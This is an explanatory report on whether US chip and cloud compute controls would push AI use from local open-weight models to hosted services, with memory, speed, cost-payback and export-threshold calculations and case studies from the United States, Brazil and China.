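# Would chip and compute controls push AI use from local machines to hosted services?

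## Local models, hosted services and the controls in question

People can run an AI model on their own computer or use a hosted service, where a company runs the model in a data center. Most people use a hosted service. The United States restricts who may buy the most powerful AI chips, and since November 2026 it has also restricted who may use large numbers of them remotely. Researchers have proposed going further, with identity checks on cloud customers, licenses for large training runs and limits on publishing models. Measures like these could push AI use off users' own machines and into services that a company can monitor and shut off. The size of the shift would depend on what each measure covers and on who the user is, so it would differ for a gamer in the United States, a small firm in Brazil and a company headquartered in China.

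### What running a model involves

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on large clusters of chips. Each time somebody asks the finished model something, it performs inference. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines inference as the process in which an AI generates outputs from a given input.

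Inference requires a model's weights and a machine with enough memory to hold them. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026), a study of the software that runs models on home computers, explains that the computer streams billions of weights from memory to the processor to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). On many home machines, this transfer limits speed more than the arithmetic does. Quantization, which means storing the weights in fewer bits, reduces the amount of data to move but lowers quality somewhat.

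Developers decide whether outsiders can get a model's weights. Companies such as Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private. Others publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI, which keeps its leading models closed, released two open-weight models in August 2025. People often call such models open source, but most come without the training data and code that the term implies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stress that a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall weights that others have already copied.

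### Four routes to a model

These two facts, who has the weights and who has the hardware, give four routes.

| Route | Who runs the model | What others can see | Who can stop the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local inference: an open-weight model on the user's own machine | The user | Nothing, unless the user shares it | Nobody, once the user has the weights and the hardware |
| Rented compute: chips hired from a cloud company, with a model of the customer's choice | The customer | The cloud company knows the customer's account and volume of use, and often little about the content | The cloud company, on its own chips only |
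| Third-party host: an open-weight model that another company runs | The host | The host can see requests and answers; the model's developer sees neither | The host, though rivals may offer the same model |
| Closed model from its developer | The developer, sometimes through a cloud partner | The developer can see requests and answers | The developer |

Local inference became practical for ordinary users in March 2023, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a free tool that ran Meta's LLaMA model on a normal computer's processor. Popular desktop programs such as Ollama and LM Studio now build on it. Once users have downloaded a model's weights, they can run it without going through any company. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules at the inference stage. It treats models run at home as a gap in their coverage, because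 mechanisms that work through a commercial platform are less effective where there is no platform. Users can also retrain the model or remove its safety features without the developer knowing.

A customer who rents compute still chooses the model and can alter it, but another company owns the hardware. Cloud companies already keep usage records for billing and resource management, and could probably tell whether a large customer is training a model or running one at scale, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024). Seeing what the customer does with the model is harder. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that a customer's identity should be easy to establish, because firms already give the same documents to their banks. But a customer's stated purpose is difficult to verify, and some cloud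 companies sell "confidential" computing designed to keep them from seeing the customer's data. Even without that barrier, cloud providers generally say as a matter of policy that they do not monitor workloads, though they have the technical means, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis.

A third-party host runs an open-weight model so that the customer doesn't have to. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of such services, lists 19 endpoints (addresses to which software can send requests) for a single OpenAI open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, at companies including Cerebras, Groq, Amazon and Microsoft. Each host can monitor its own traffic and refuse a customer, but that customer can try another host, so each host has only limited power to stop someone from using the model.

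The developer of a closed model has the most control over its use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful systems, lists what a hosting developer can do: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect odd patterns, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. Developers lose all of these powers over downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues note, however, that even a hosting developer has a limited view of how customers finally use its model. For example, a company whose model writes a piece of code for a customer does not learn where the code ends up.

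People loosely call everything except local inference "hosted", because the computation happens in somebody else's data center. But a firm that moves from its own server to rented chips keeps almost all its freedom, whereas the developer of a closed model can supervise how customers use it. The narrower term "hosted service" means a model that a company runs and the customer reaches over the internet. It includes models run by third-party hosts and closed developers, but not rented compute.

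### Three families of control

The oldest family of controls limits chips. An export license is the government permission a seller needs before sending a controlled item to a given country or customer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules. It has widened the rules on AI chips since October 2022, with some reversals. Its latest, the November 2026 rule (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026), has been in force since November 19. Export rules apply to goods that leave the country or change hands abroad. Tan notes that a sale inside the United States to a company operating there is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent.

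Other controls require checks on cloud customers. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a seller to establish who its customers are, as banks must. Egan and Heim proposed such a rule for companies that rent out AI computing power, and the Commerce Department drafted one in 2024. Heim and colleagues aim their version at the few large firms able to develop or deploy the most advanced systems, and say it should not burden individuals and small businesses. The November 2026 rule goes beyond identity checks and can require a license before a data center abroad supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

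The last group, licensing proposals, would require permission to carry out a large training run, own many advanced chips, or publish a model's weights. The MAIAM proposal, for example, would still allow open release of models in its two lower tiers but bar it for the most capable tier. Most of these proposals have not been enacted. The nearest existing law is the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk and puts extra duties on its developer. Ansari surveyed such thresholds and found none that imposes an obligation on inference.

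The families of controls push use in different directions. A chip limit makes hardware harder to own, which favors hosted use, though hosts buy chips too and may face the same limit. A check on cloud customers makes renting more troublesome, which gives people who can afford a machine a reason to buy one. A ban on publishing weights would restrict local inference, rented compute and third-party hosts, and only closed developers would be unaffected. It would affect only new models, because older weights are already public.

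### What decides where someone runs a model

Four things determine whether a given user runs AI locally or through a hosted service. The user must be able to get the hardware, legally and in practice. They must also be able to afford it, and a control can raise prices even for buyers it does not restrict. A good enough model must fit on the machine, and what counts as good enough depends on the task and changes over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less earlier. Finally, a hosted service must be open to the user, which depends on nationality, corporate ownership and the host's terms.

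Not all open-weight models can be run at home, though the term is often taken to mean that they can. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest ones need substantial computing power and expertise to run. Most individuals who use those models therefore already depend on a third-party host or rented chips, so a tighter chip rule cannot move them off local machines.

Suppose a control does change one of the four factors for somebody who runs models locally, or was about to. That person can respond in four ways:

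- move to a hosted service, or to rented compute;
- stay local with a weaker model, perhaps a more heavily quantized one on older hardware;
- buy from another supplier, whether a rival chipmaker, a second-hand dealer or a smuggler;
- go without.

The prediction is fully right only about users who move to a hosted service. It is half right about those who rent compute, since their work leaves the premises but they still control the model. How people divide among the four responses depends heavily on why they ran a model locally. Someone who did it to save money will probably switch when a hosted service becomes cheaper. Tse and colleagues list other motives, including data that must stay on the premises and the lack of a reliable internet connection. A clinic that may not send out patient records cannot switch to a hosted service at any price, and is more likely to accept a weaker model or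 do without one.

Lee and colleagues note that large language models already reach users mostly through cloud services. Only a minority of users run models locally, so even if controls had a strong effect on them, it might barely show in total usage.

This suggests an order for judging any control. The first question is what people can run on their own machines and what it costs, since a hardware rule affects only those for whom local inference was a real option. The next questions are which chips and buyers the rule covers, whether the cloud rules still let those buyers use hosted services, and what the licensing proposals would add. China has been under American chip controls since 2022, so its experience can be used to test the prediction. The consequences for oversight, misuse, privacy and independence come last, because their size depends on how many people switch and what they switch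 to.

### Three cases and a common mistake

A rule on data center chips does not necessarily reach home users, and people who lose access to hardware cannot always use a hosted service instead. Loose discussion of this subject often assumes otherwise, and three cases show where each assumption fails.

Export controls do not prohibit a home user in the United States with a gaming PC from buying a graphics card at a local shop or running a downloaded model on it, but they can still cause some nuisance. In October 2026, *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* (Morales, 2026) reported that the American retailer was asking buyers of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card for identification, the place of installation and a promise to keep the card in the country. The paperwork follows federal guidance against diversion (the rerouting of chips to forbidden buyers), but the government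 does not appear to require the declaration, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). Some buyers will resent the paperwork, but it seems unlikely to push many of them to a hosted service.

Under the November 2026 rule, advanced chips bound for Brazil need a license because the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule's limits on remote use are aimed at companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, so a small Brazilian firm that wants its own AI server can still use a hosted service instead. The prediction that controls would push AI use to hosted services looks most plausible in this case, provided that the server would contain a covered chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives a related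 warning that restrictions designed for rich countries may deepen other countries' dependence on foreign infrastructure.

The second assumption is the problem for a company headquartered in China. BIS guidance of May 2026, summarized in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, confirms that the license requirement for advanced chips applies wherever the buyer is located if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. For years such companies could get around this by renting computing power, because BIS had taken the position since 2009 that supplying it remotely fell outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In one case Tan describes, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center without owning any. It trained its own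 models on this rented compute, a route the November 2026 rule now restricts for large users. A Chinese firm that loses this route may turn to chips made in China, which Beijing was already pressing its technology companies to adopt.

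## Estimating what people can run on their own machines, and at what cost

Whether someone can realistically run a model locally depends on how much memory the model needs and how fast it will run. Anyone can calculate both from the model's published size and the computer's specification sheet. Comparing the cost with that of a hosted service takes more guesswork, because the top gaming card now sells for more than three times its list price and the price of a hosted answer depends heavily on the model.

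### Memory and speed

The space that a model's weights take up depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits store each one:

*bytes of weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for published weights, and 15 GB when quantized to 4 bits. In practice, 4-bit files are slightly larger because some parts of the model keep more bits, so Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5.

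The machine also needs working memory. As a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with the length of the text. For a text of 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 words), Epoch AI allows roughly 7 GB for the cache and another 2 GB for the software itself. On those assumptions, the largest model that fits on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory has about 27 billion parameters, and the largest that fits on a card with 32 GB has about 40 billion.

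Because reading the weights usually takes a home machine longer than the arithmetic, speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the machine can read its memory. That sets a rough ceiling:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

An ordinary (dense) model uses every parameter for every token, so one with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits has to read about 40 GB per token. Apple's M4 Max laptop chip can read 546 GB a second, which limits it to about 14 tokens a second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports 8 to 12 in practice.

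A mixture-of-experts model runs faster than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters for every token. Most of its parameters are in groups called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of these for each token. All the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may use different ones, but the processor reads only the ones picked. The total number of parameters therefore determines whether the model fits in memory, and the number active per token largely determines how fast it runs.

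OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. Its 63 GB file is 50% larger than that of the dense 70-billion-parameter model, yet it generates 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop, about five times as fast. The formula gives a limit of nearly 200. It is only a loose upper limit for mixture-of-experts models, probably because arithmetic and other overheads take up most of the time when there is little data to read from memory for each token.

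### Three worked examples

A dense model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, fits on a 32 GB gaming card. The weights need about 16 GB, and the cache and software bring the total to 25 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card, reads about 1,800 GB a second from its memory, so it can generate at most about 110 tokens a second, much faster than people read.

Long texts need more memory. Some reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, average 20,000 tokens of output, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache then grows to about 16 GB. This brings the total to 34 GB, and the model no longer fits. The user can compress the cache, or move part of the model into the computer's main memory and run it much more slowly.

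A 128 GB laptop can hold a much larger model if the model is compressed. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token, and would need at least 142 GB at 4 bits. A programmer known as antirez published an 80.8 GB version that stores most of the experts at about 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8, for an average of about 2.3 bits per parameter. Apple's M5 Max chip reads 614 GB a second, so it could generate at most about 47 tokens a second even if all 13 billion active parameters took 8 bits each. A dense model with a file of the same size would generate fewer than 8.

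*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that speed drops by 30 to 50 percent once a text passes about 10,000 tokens, and that the larger mixture-of-experts models barely work beyond 64,000 tokens.

A trillion-parameter model such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 fits on neither machine, because it needs 500 to 540 GB at 4 bits. A typical 4-bit file would be slightly too big even for Apple's largest desktop, the Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, which started at $22,299 in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) matched the 8-bit version of Kimi K2 to sixteen of Nvidia's A100 data center chips, which they priced at $240,000.

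Other leading open-weight models are only a little smaller. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and Osman (2026) estimated in a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, that it needs eight professional graphics cards or a special workstation. A Brazilian firm or a company headquartered in China that wants to run such a model itself would need the kind of hardware that export rules target.

### How far local models trail the best ones

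The capability lag is the time between the best closed models reaching some level of ability and other models reaching it. The best open-weight models trail by a few months, and open-weight models small enough to run on a home machine are further behind.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far the best open models that fit on a single top gaming card of the day lagged behind the best models of any kind. It drew a trend line through each group's scores and measured the average time between the two lines. The gap was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, and a little over 7 months on two sets of difficult exam questions. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models.

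Epoch AI warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena figure is consistent with that warning, since LM Arena is the only one of the four measures based entirely on people's preferences.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, regardless of size, lagged the leading models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher to count as having caught up. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap does not seem to be closing on this measure. Epoch AI says the true gap may be wider because open-weight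 models tend to do worse on private tests that developers cannot practice for, and closed developers do not always release their best models.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in August by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found a similar lag but a more optimistic trend. They divided the history of language models into three periods, each with its own benchmarks, and timed how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. The time roughly halved from one period to the next. In the latest period, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5, one open model matched Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and another matched GPT-5.2 in 6. They still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher on their own tests, which is some reason to treat all lags measured this way as lower limits.

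Epoch AI's 2026 scores allow a rough update for consumer machines. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scored 144.9. Epoch AI lists it as the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, which is small enough for a 32 GB card. Its score falls between those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 from that April (147.3). That puts the small model ten to twelve months behind, at the long end of the 2025 range. This estimate is very uncertain because the plausible range for the model's score is 141 to 151, but it suggests that consumer machines have not been catching up with the frontier.

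Someone who already owns a machine may care less about the lag than about how much more the machine can do than it could a year ago. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* measures this with the hardware held constant. For each of five dates between May 2024 and May 2026, the article picks a leading open-weight model that fits in 128 GB and runs at 5 tokens a second or faster on the top MacBook Pro. The models scored 10, 16, 14, 33 and 47 on the Artificial Analysis index.

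The dip to 14 shows that the picks were not always the best models available. The scores come from full-precision hosted copies, and a 4-bit copy on the laptop would typically score 1 to 3 points lower. The article gives a doubling time of 10.7 months for local AI, against 24 months for the number of transistors on a chip, but points on a test index do not double in the same sense. The rise is real, and it came almost entirely from better models, since the laptop's memory limit did not change.

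Qwen3.6 27B, a dense model released in April 2026, scored 46, one point below the best model on the list. Its 15 GB file fits on a gaming card, so by this measure the most expensive laptop had almost no advantage over a good gaming PC.

Coding agents, which work through long tasks by running commands and reading the results, are a harder test of local models than exam questions. Osman, whose company helps people run AI locally, said that no local model worked well in a coding agent until GLM 4.5 arrived in July 2025, and that its smaller version needed four older gaming cards or one professional card. By 2026, he said, a single gaming card could run a much more capable model.

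Osman forecast that models equal to GLM 5.2 would run on a 32 GB card by late 2027, and called this conservative. Cloutier and colleagues found that GLM 5.2 had caught up with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If Osman's date is right, home users will get that level of agent ability about two years after it first went on sale, rather than the 6 to 12 months that general benchmarks suggest.

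### How much everyday work a local model can do

Most people do not need the best model for most of what they ask. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 small open models on about a million queries. Half were real prompts that people sent to ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning questions. For the chat prompts, a local model's answer counted as a success if another AI model judged it at least as good as that of a much larger open model, Qwen3-235B. The other questions had known correct answers.

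The best single local model of 2025, gpt-oss-120B, succeeded on 71.3 percent of queries, up from 48.7 percent for the best model of 2024 and 23.2 percent for the best of 2023. Local models did much better at chat than at reasoning. The top model succeeded 88.9 percent of the time at chat and 64.9 percent at reasoning.

The headline figure is higher, at 88.7 percent, but it counts a query as answered if any of the 20 or more local models got it right. Users can't know in advance which model that will be, so the figure is an upper limit. The local models as a group also beat the closed ones on some of the question sets because they had 20 or more tries at each question, while the closed models had three.

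The relevant numbers are lower for a home user, because the model that scored 71.3 percent needs 63 GB. Of the models that fit easily on a gaming card, Qwen3-14B succeeded on 60.0 percent and Qwen3-8B on 57.5 percent. Models of that size have improved since, but a local user probably still gets a noticeably worse answer on a good share of questions, and may not notice which ones. The main tests also used single questions, not long conversations or agent work.

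A person can also use both local and hosted models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a system that sent easy queries to small local models and difficult ones to a large model in a data center. With a router that chose correctly 80 percent of the time, the total cost fell by 59 percent compared with sending everything to the large model. A control on hardware would change the share of such a person's queries that run locally, without forcing them to choose only one option.

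### When buying a machine pays for itself

Pan and colleagues published the most detailed cost comparison. The payback time in months is:

*price of the hardware ÷ (monthly bill for the hosted service − monthly cost of electricity)*

One analysis compared the cost of running nine open models locally with the cost of several commercial services at 2025 prices. The hardware paid for itself in 0.3 to 3 months for small models on one RTX 5090, 2.3 to 34 months for medium models on one or two data center chips, and 4.3 to 69.3 months for the largest models.

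These results depend on some generous assumptions. The calculation prices the RTX 5090 at $2,000 and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer and of staff. It also assumes that the machine runs at full capacity for eight hours every working day, which for the best small model means about 127 million tokens a month. Yet Pan and colleagues recommend that setup to small firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, and quote the same payback period of 0.3 to 3 months. At 10 million tokens a month, GPT-5 would have cost about $71 a month, so a $2,000 card would have taken more than two years to pay for itself.

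It is also doubtful that the model would fit on the card. The estimate assumes 8 bits per parameter, at which a 32-billion-parameter model fills a 32 GB card and leaves no room for the cache. The estimated speed of 200 tokens a second is more than three times the maximum for a single user at that precision, so the card could reach it only by serving several requests at once.

The table below repeats the calculation for a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, running at 110 tokens a second on an RTX 5090. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 22 cents per million tokens. The table uses two prices for the card, the original $2,000 and $6,599, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported as the lowest price at the retailer Newegg in mid-November 2026.

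It also uses two prices for the hosted service. The higher, $7.08 per million tokens, is what GPT-5 cost in 2025 under the mix of input and output that Pan and colleagues assumed. The lower, 71 cents, is a tenth of that, chosen as an illustration rather than taken from a quoted price. The lower price is probably the fairer comparison, because a model that runs at home is roughly as capable as hosted models were a year earlier, and the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that this price fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

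| Use per month | Payback against $7.08 per million tokens: card at $2,000 | Same, card at $6,599 | Payback against $0.71 per million tokens: card at $2,000 | Same, card at $6,599 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light: 1 million tokens, about 30 short exchanges a day | 24 years | 80 years | Over 300 years | Over 1,000 years |
| Heavy: 10 million tokens, a busy small office | 2.4 years | 8 years | 34 years | 112 years |
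| Agents: 100 million tokens, about 250 hours of running time | 3 months | 10 months | 3.4 years | 11 years |

A light user never recovers the cost of a card at any of these prices. Hosted services were already cheaper for light users before the shortage and before any controls, and many offer a free version. Light users who run models locally either own the machine for another reason, usually games, or have a reason other than money to run them locally. A US home user who already has a card pays only for electricity, so higher card prices don't affect them until the card needs replacing.

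Hardware prices matter most to people who run agents. The card still pays for itself within a year if it replaces an expensive hosted model, but if it replaces a cheap one, the payback period has risen from 3.4 years to 11, which is longer than most people would keep the card. This is the group that a control could plausibly move to hosted services by raising prices, and it is small.

Agent work also tends to use many more input tokens than output tokens, but Pan and colleagues counted two output tokens for every input token. Reversing that ratio lowers the GPT-5 bill and lengthens the 10 months to about 17.

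A proper server would cost the small Brazilian firm more. Pan and colleagues priced two A100 chips, enough to run gpt-oss-120B, at $30,000. Compared with buying tokens at GPT-5's 2025 price, the payback would take about 35 years at 10 million tokens a month and three and a half years at 100 million. A firm of that size that still wants a server probably has a reason other than money, so a higher price would make it hesitate, but a cheap hosted service might not persuade it to use one instead.

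Hosts can charge so little partly because they share each machine among many users. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data center chip serving 64 requests at once produced 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as the same chip serving one at a time. A home machine that serves one person cannot match that efficiency, and it sits idle for most of the day.

Osman expects hosted services to lose their subsidies and to place more limits on users, and sees a card partly as protection against both. If hosted tokens became several times more expensive, heavy users would again have a reason to buy a card.

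### The memory shortage as a test

From 2025 on, AI data centers bought so much memory that prices rose steeply for other buyers. Global revenue from DRAM, the standard type of working memory, rose 369 percent in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew by only about 4 percent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This implies that the average price was about four and a half times what it had been a year earlier.

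Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) found that the price of a 64 GB kit of fast memory had risen from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400 in a year. Their article on the hardware site GamersNexus, *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, is angry but well documented. They blame three-to-five-year contracts in which manufacturers commit 50 to 70 percent of their output to their 5 to 16 largest customers.

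Graphics card prices rose next. By the start of September 2026, the RTX 5090 cost at least $5,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*). Later that month it disappeared from American online shops, and resellers asked as much as $9,500 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*). It returned in November at $6,599, the price used above. The next card down, the RTX 5080, reached $2,000 against a list price of $999 (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*).

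TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock price in ten countries, including Brazil, found that graphics card prices had risen 35 percent overall in three months. The entry-level RTX 5050 sold for 68 percent above its list price in the United States and 41 percent above it on average across the ten countries.

High-memory computers, the other way to run a large model at home, became very expensive. In June Apple raised the price of its cheapest MacBook Pro by $400 to $1,999 (Tyson 2026, *RAM crisis bites Apple as unprecedented Mac and iPad price rises arrive*). By November the most expensive MacBook Pro cost $15,000 (James 2026, *Apple's new MacBook Pro tops out at $15K*). The memory upgrade alone costs $15,500 on the 512 GB Mac Studio, about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as the same upgrade in 2025.

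The shortage helps show how chip controls might affect AI use, because it raised the cost of local AI by more than most controls could, in countries where no rule stopped people from buying hardware. Demand from smugglers may explain some of the price rise for the RTX 5090, which is under export control, but ordinary memory kits went up even more. If expensive hardware pushes people toward hosted services, we should see that shift in 2026.

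The evidence is suggestive at best. Global PC shipments fell 20 percent in 12 months, according to *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent* (Hale, 2026). This shows that buyers respond to price, but the figure covers all PCs, most of which were not bought to run AI models. People who put off buying a computer have not necessarily moved anything to the cloud, and many will have kept their old one.

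Burke and colleagues report that small businesses can no longer afford to upgrade their own servers and are renting cloud capacity instead. They also report that Amazon expects more customers for this reason, though Amazon sells cloud services and so has an interest in that forecast. It is still plausible that upgrade costs push users to the cloud, especially firms, which often have to replace equipment on a schedule.

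The test is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, demand for hosted AI caused the shortage. Hosted use would have grown quickly in 2026 whatever a memory kit cost, so its growth while home hardware was expensive is weak evidence that high prices caused it. Second, local models improved while hardware became more expensive. On the 128 GB laptop, the best available score rose from 33 in October 2025 to 47 in May 2026. People who already had a good machine got a better model for free in the same months that newcomers could hardly afford the hardware.

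High prices are therefore much more likely to keep new people from taking up local AI than to drive out those who already have the hardware. A control that raised prices would probably have the same effect, reducing local use slowly as machines wore out. For US home users, the shortage has already been a far bigger obstacle than an identity check at purchase.

The shortage may not last. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) reports a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that memory prices will stabilize in 2027 and fall in 2028. The manufacturers expect relief to take years longer, and Burke and colleagues fear that the long contracts will keep consumer prices high even then. Either way, the shortage will overlap with the first year or more of the November 2026 rule. Anyone studying a fall in local use in 2027 will have to separate the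 effect of the rule from that of memory prices.

### How much AI use is local

Nobody seems to have a good count of the queries people run on local machines, since these leave no record with anyone else. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that large models in data centers handle most queries, but they give no measured share for local machines.

Download counts, which Hugging Face publishes for each model, are the most obvious substitute for data on local use, but they measure copies of files rather than use. One person may download a model and try it for an evening, while another uses a single copy daily for years. Hosts and researchers download the same files, and automated systems may fetch them repeatedly. The counts also exclude downloads from other sites and private copies.

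Researchers could survey users directly, but people who answer a survey about local AI are likely to be enthusiasts, and ordinary users may not know whether a feature in their phone or word processor runs on the device.

Token counts are more reliable, but they exist only for hosted services. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume that OpenAI handled through its API at the end of March. This shows that demand for open-weight models is large, but it doesn't measure local inference, since all of those tokens passed through a data center.

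At the light use in the table above, a million tokens a month, it would take 1.2 billion people to match that one company's token volume. Local use by individuals is almost certainly a tiny share of all tokens, because businesses and agents account for most of the volume, but it could be a much larger share of the people using AI. A claim that controls have shifted AI use between local machines and hosted services needs to specify whether it counts tokens or people.

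## Checking which hardware a chip control covers

The memory shortage raised prices for nearly everyone who wanted a machine. An export control affects only particular sales, and they are often not the sales people have in mind when they argue about it. Five facts decide whether a US chip rule covers a purchase:

- the chip's total processing performance (TPP), the rules' measure of computing power;
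- whether the maker designed or markets the chip for data centers;
- the country it is going to;
- where the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent company, has its headquarters;
- whether a license exception applies, meaning a standing permission to export without applying for a license.

### Calculating TPP

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed by the size of the numbers it works on:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation*

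A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

Advertised speeds can be misleading. For example, Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion "AI operations" a second, but that figure counts 4-bit operations and assumes sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero. Sparsity doubles the figure here and doesn't count under the rules, so the card's TPP is half of 3,352, times 4 bits, or about 6,700. Multiplying its 16-bit speed, 419 trillion operations a second, by 16 gives the same result.

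| Hardware | Memory | Speed without sparsity (trillions of operations per second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, a data center chip from 2022 | 80 GB | 989 at 16 bits | 15,800 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 419 at 16 bits | 6,700 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, the top gaming card before it | 24 GB | 330 at 16 bits | 5,300 |
| Nvidia A100, a data center chip from 2020 | 40 or 80 GB | 312 at 16 bits | 5,000 |
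| Nvidia RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 225 at 16 bits | 3,600 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work | 128 GB | 500 at 4 bits | 2,000 |
| Apple laptop with M4 Max chip | up to 128 GB | about 18 at 32 bits | 600 |

Apple does not publish a comparable speed, so the last row uses outside estimates for the chip's graphics processor. Adding its separate AI processor brings the total to about 900. Newer Apple chips are faster, but they would have to be several times faster still to reach 4,800.

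The main US threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and a chip at or above it needs an export license for restricted destinations whatever its purpose. Between 1,600 and 4,800, coverage depends on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data center chip in that range falls under the main control if its density is 5.92 or more, and a second tier covers some less dense ones. According to the National Law Review, BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining many smaller data center chips into something equally powerful.

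Below a TPP of 4,800, the rules exclude chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centers. The RTX 5080 is excluded because it is a gaming card, even though its density of about 9.5 is well over the limit. Above 4,800, some exceptions are open only to chips not meant for data centers. It can be hard to tell whether a chip is meant for data centers. For example, Nvidia sells its RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with 96 GB of memory and a TPP of about 8,000, in both workstation and server editions.

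TPP is a poor guide to how well a machine runs models at home, because it measures arithmetic speed, which matters less there than memory. The laptop at the bottom of the table can hold gpt-oss-120B, but the RTX 5090 cannot, although the card's TPP is about ten times higher. A single user can therefore often run a large model on hardware far below the threshold.

### How the US rules reached Brazil

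American controls on AI chips began with China and expanded to other countries, with one large rollback in 2025. The table shows who needed a license to receive a data center chip such as the H100.

| Date | A firm in Brazil | A company in China | A Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | No license | License, normally refused | Usually no license |
| November 2023 | No license | License, normally refused | License |
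| January 2025 (AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced) | License, with an exception for smaller purchases | License, normally refused | License |
| May 2025 | No license | License, normally refused | License, though some exporters had doubts |
| January 2026 | No license | Case by case for chips up to the H200 class | License, normally refused |
| November 2026 | License, unless the buyer has a US headquarters | As in January | As in January |

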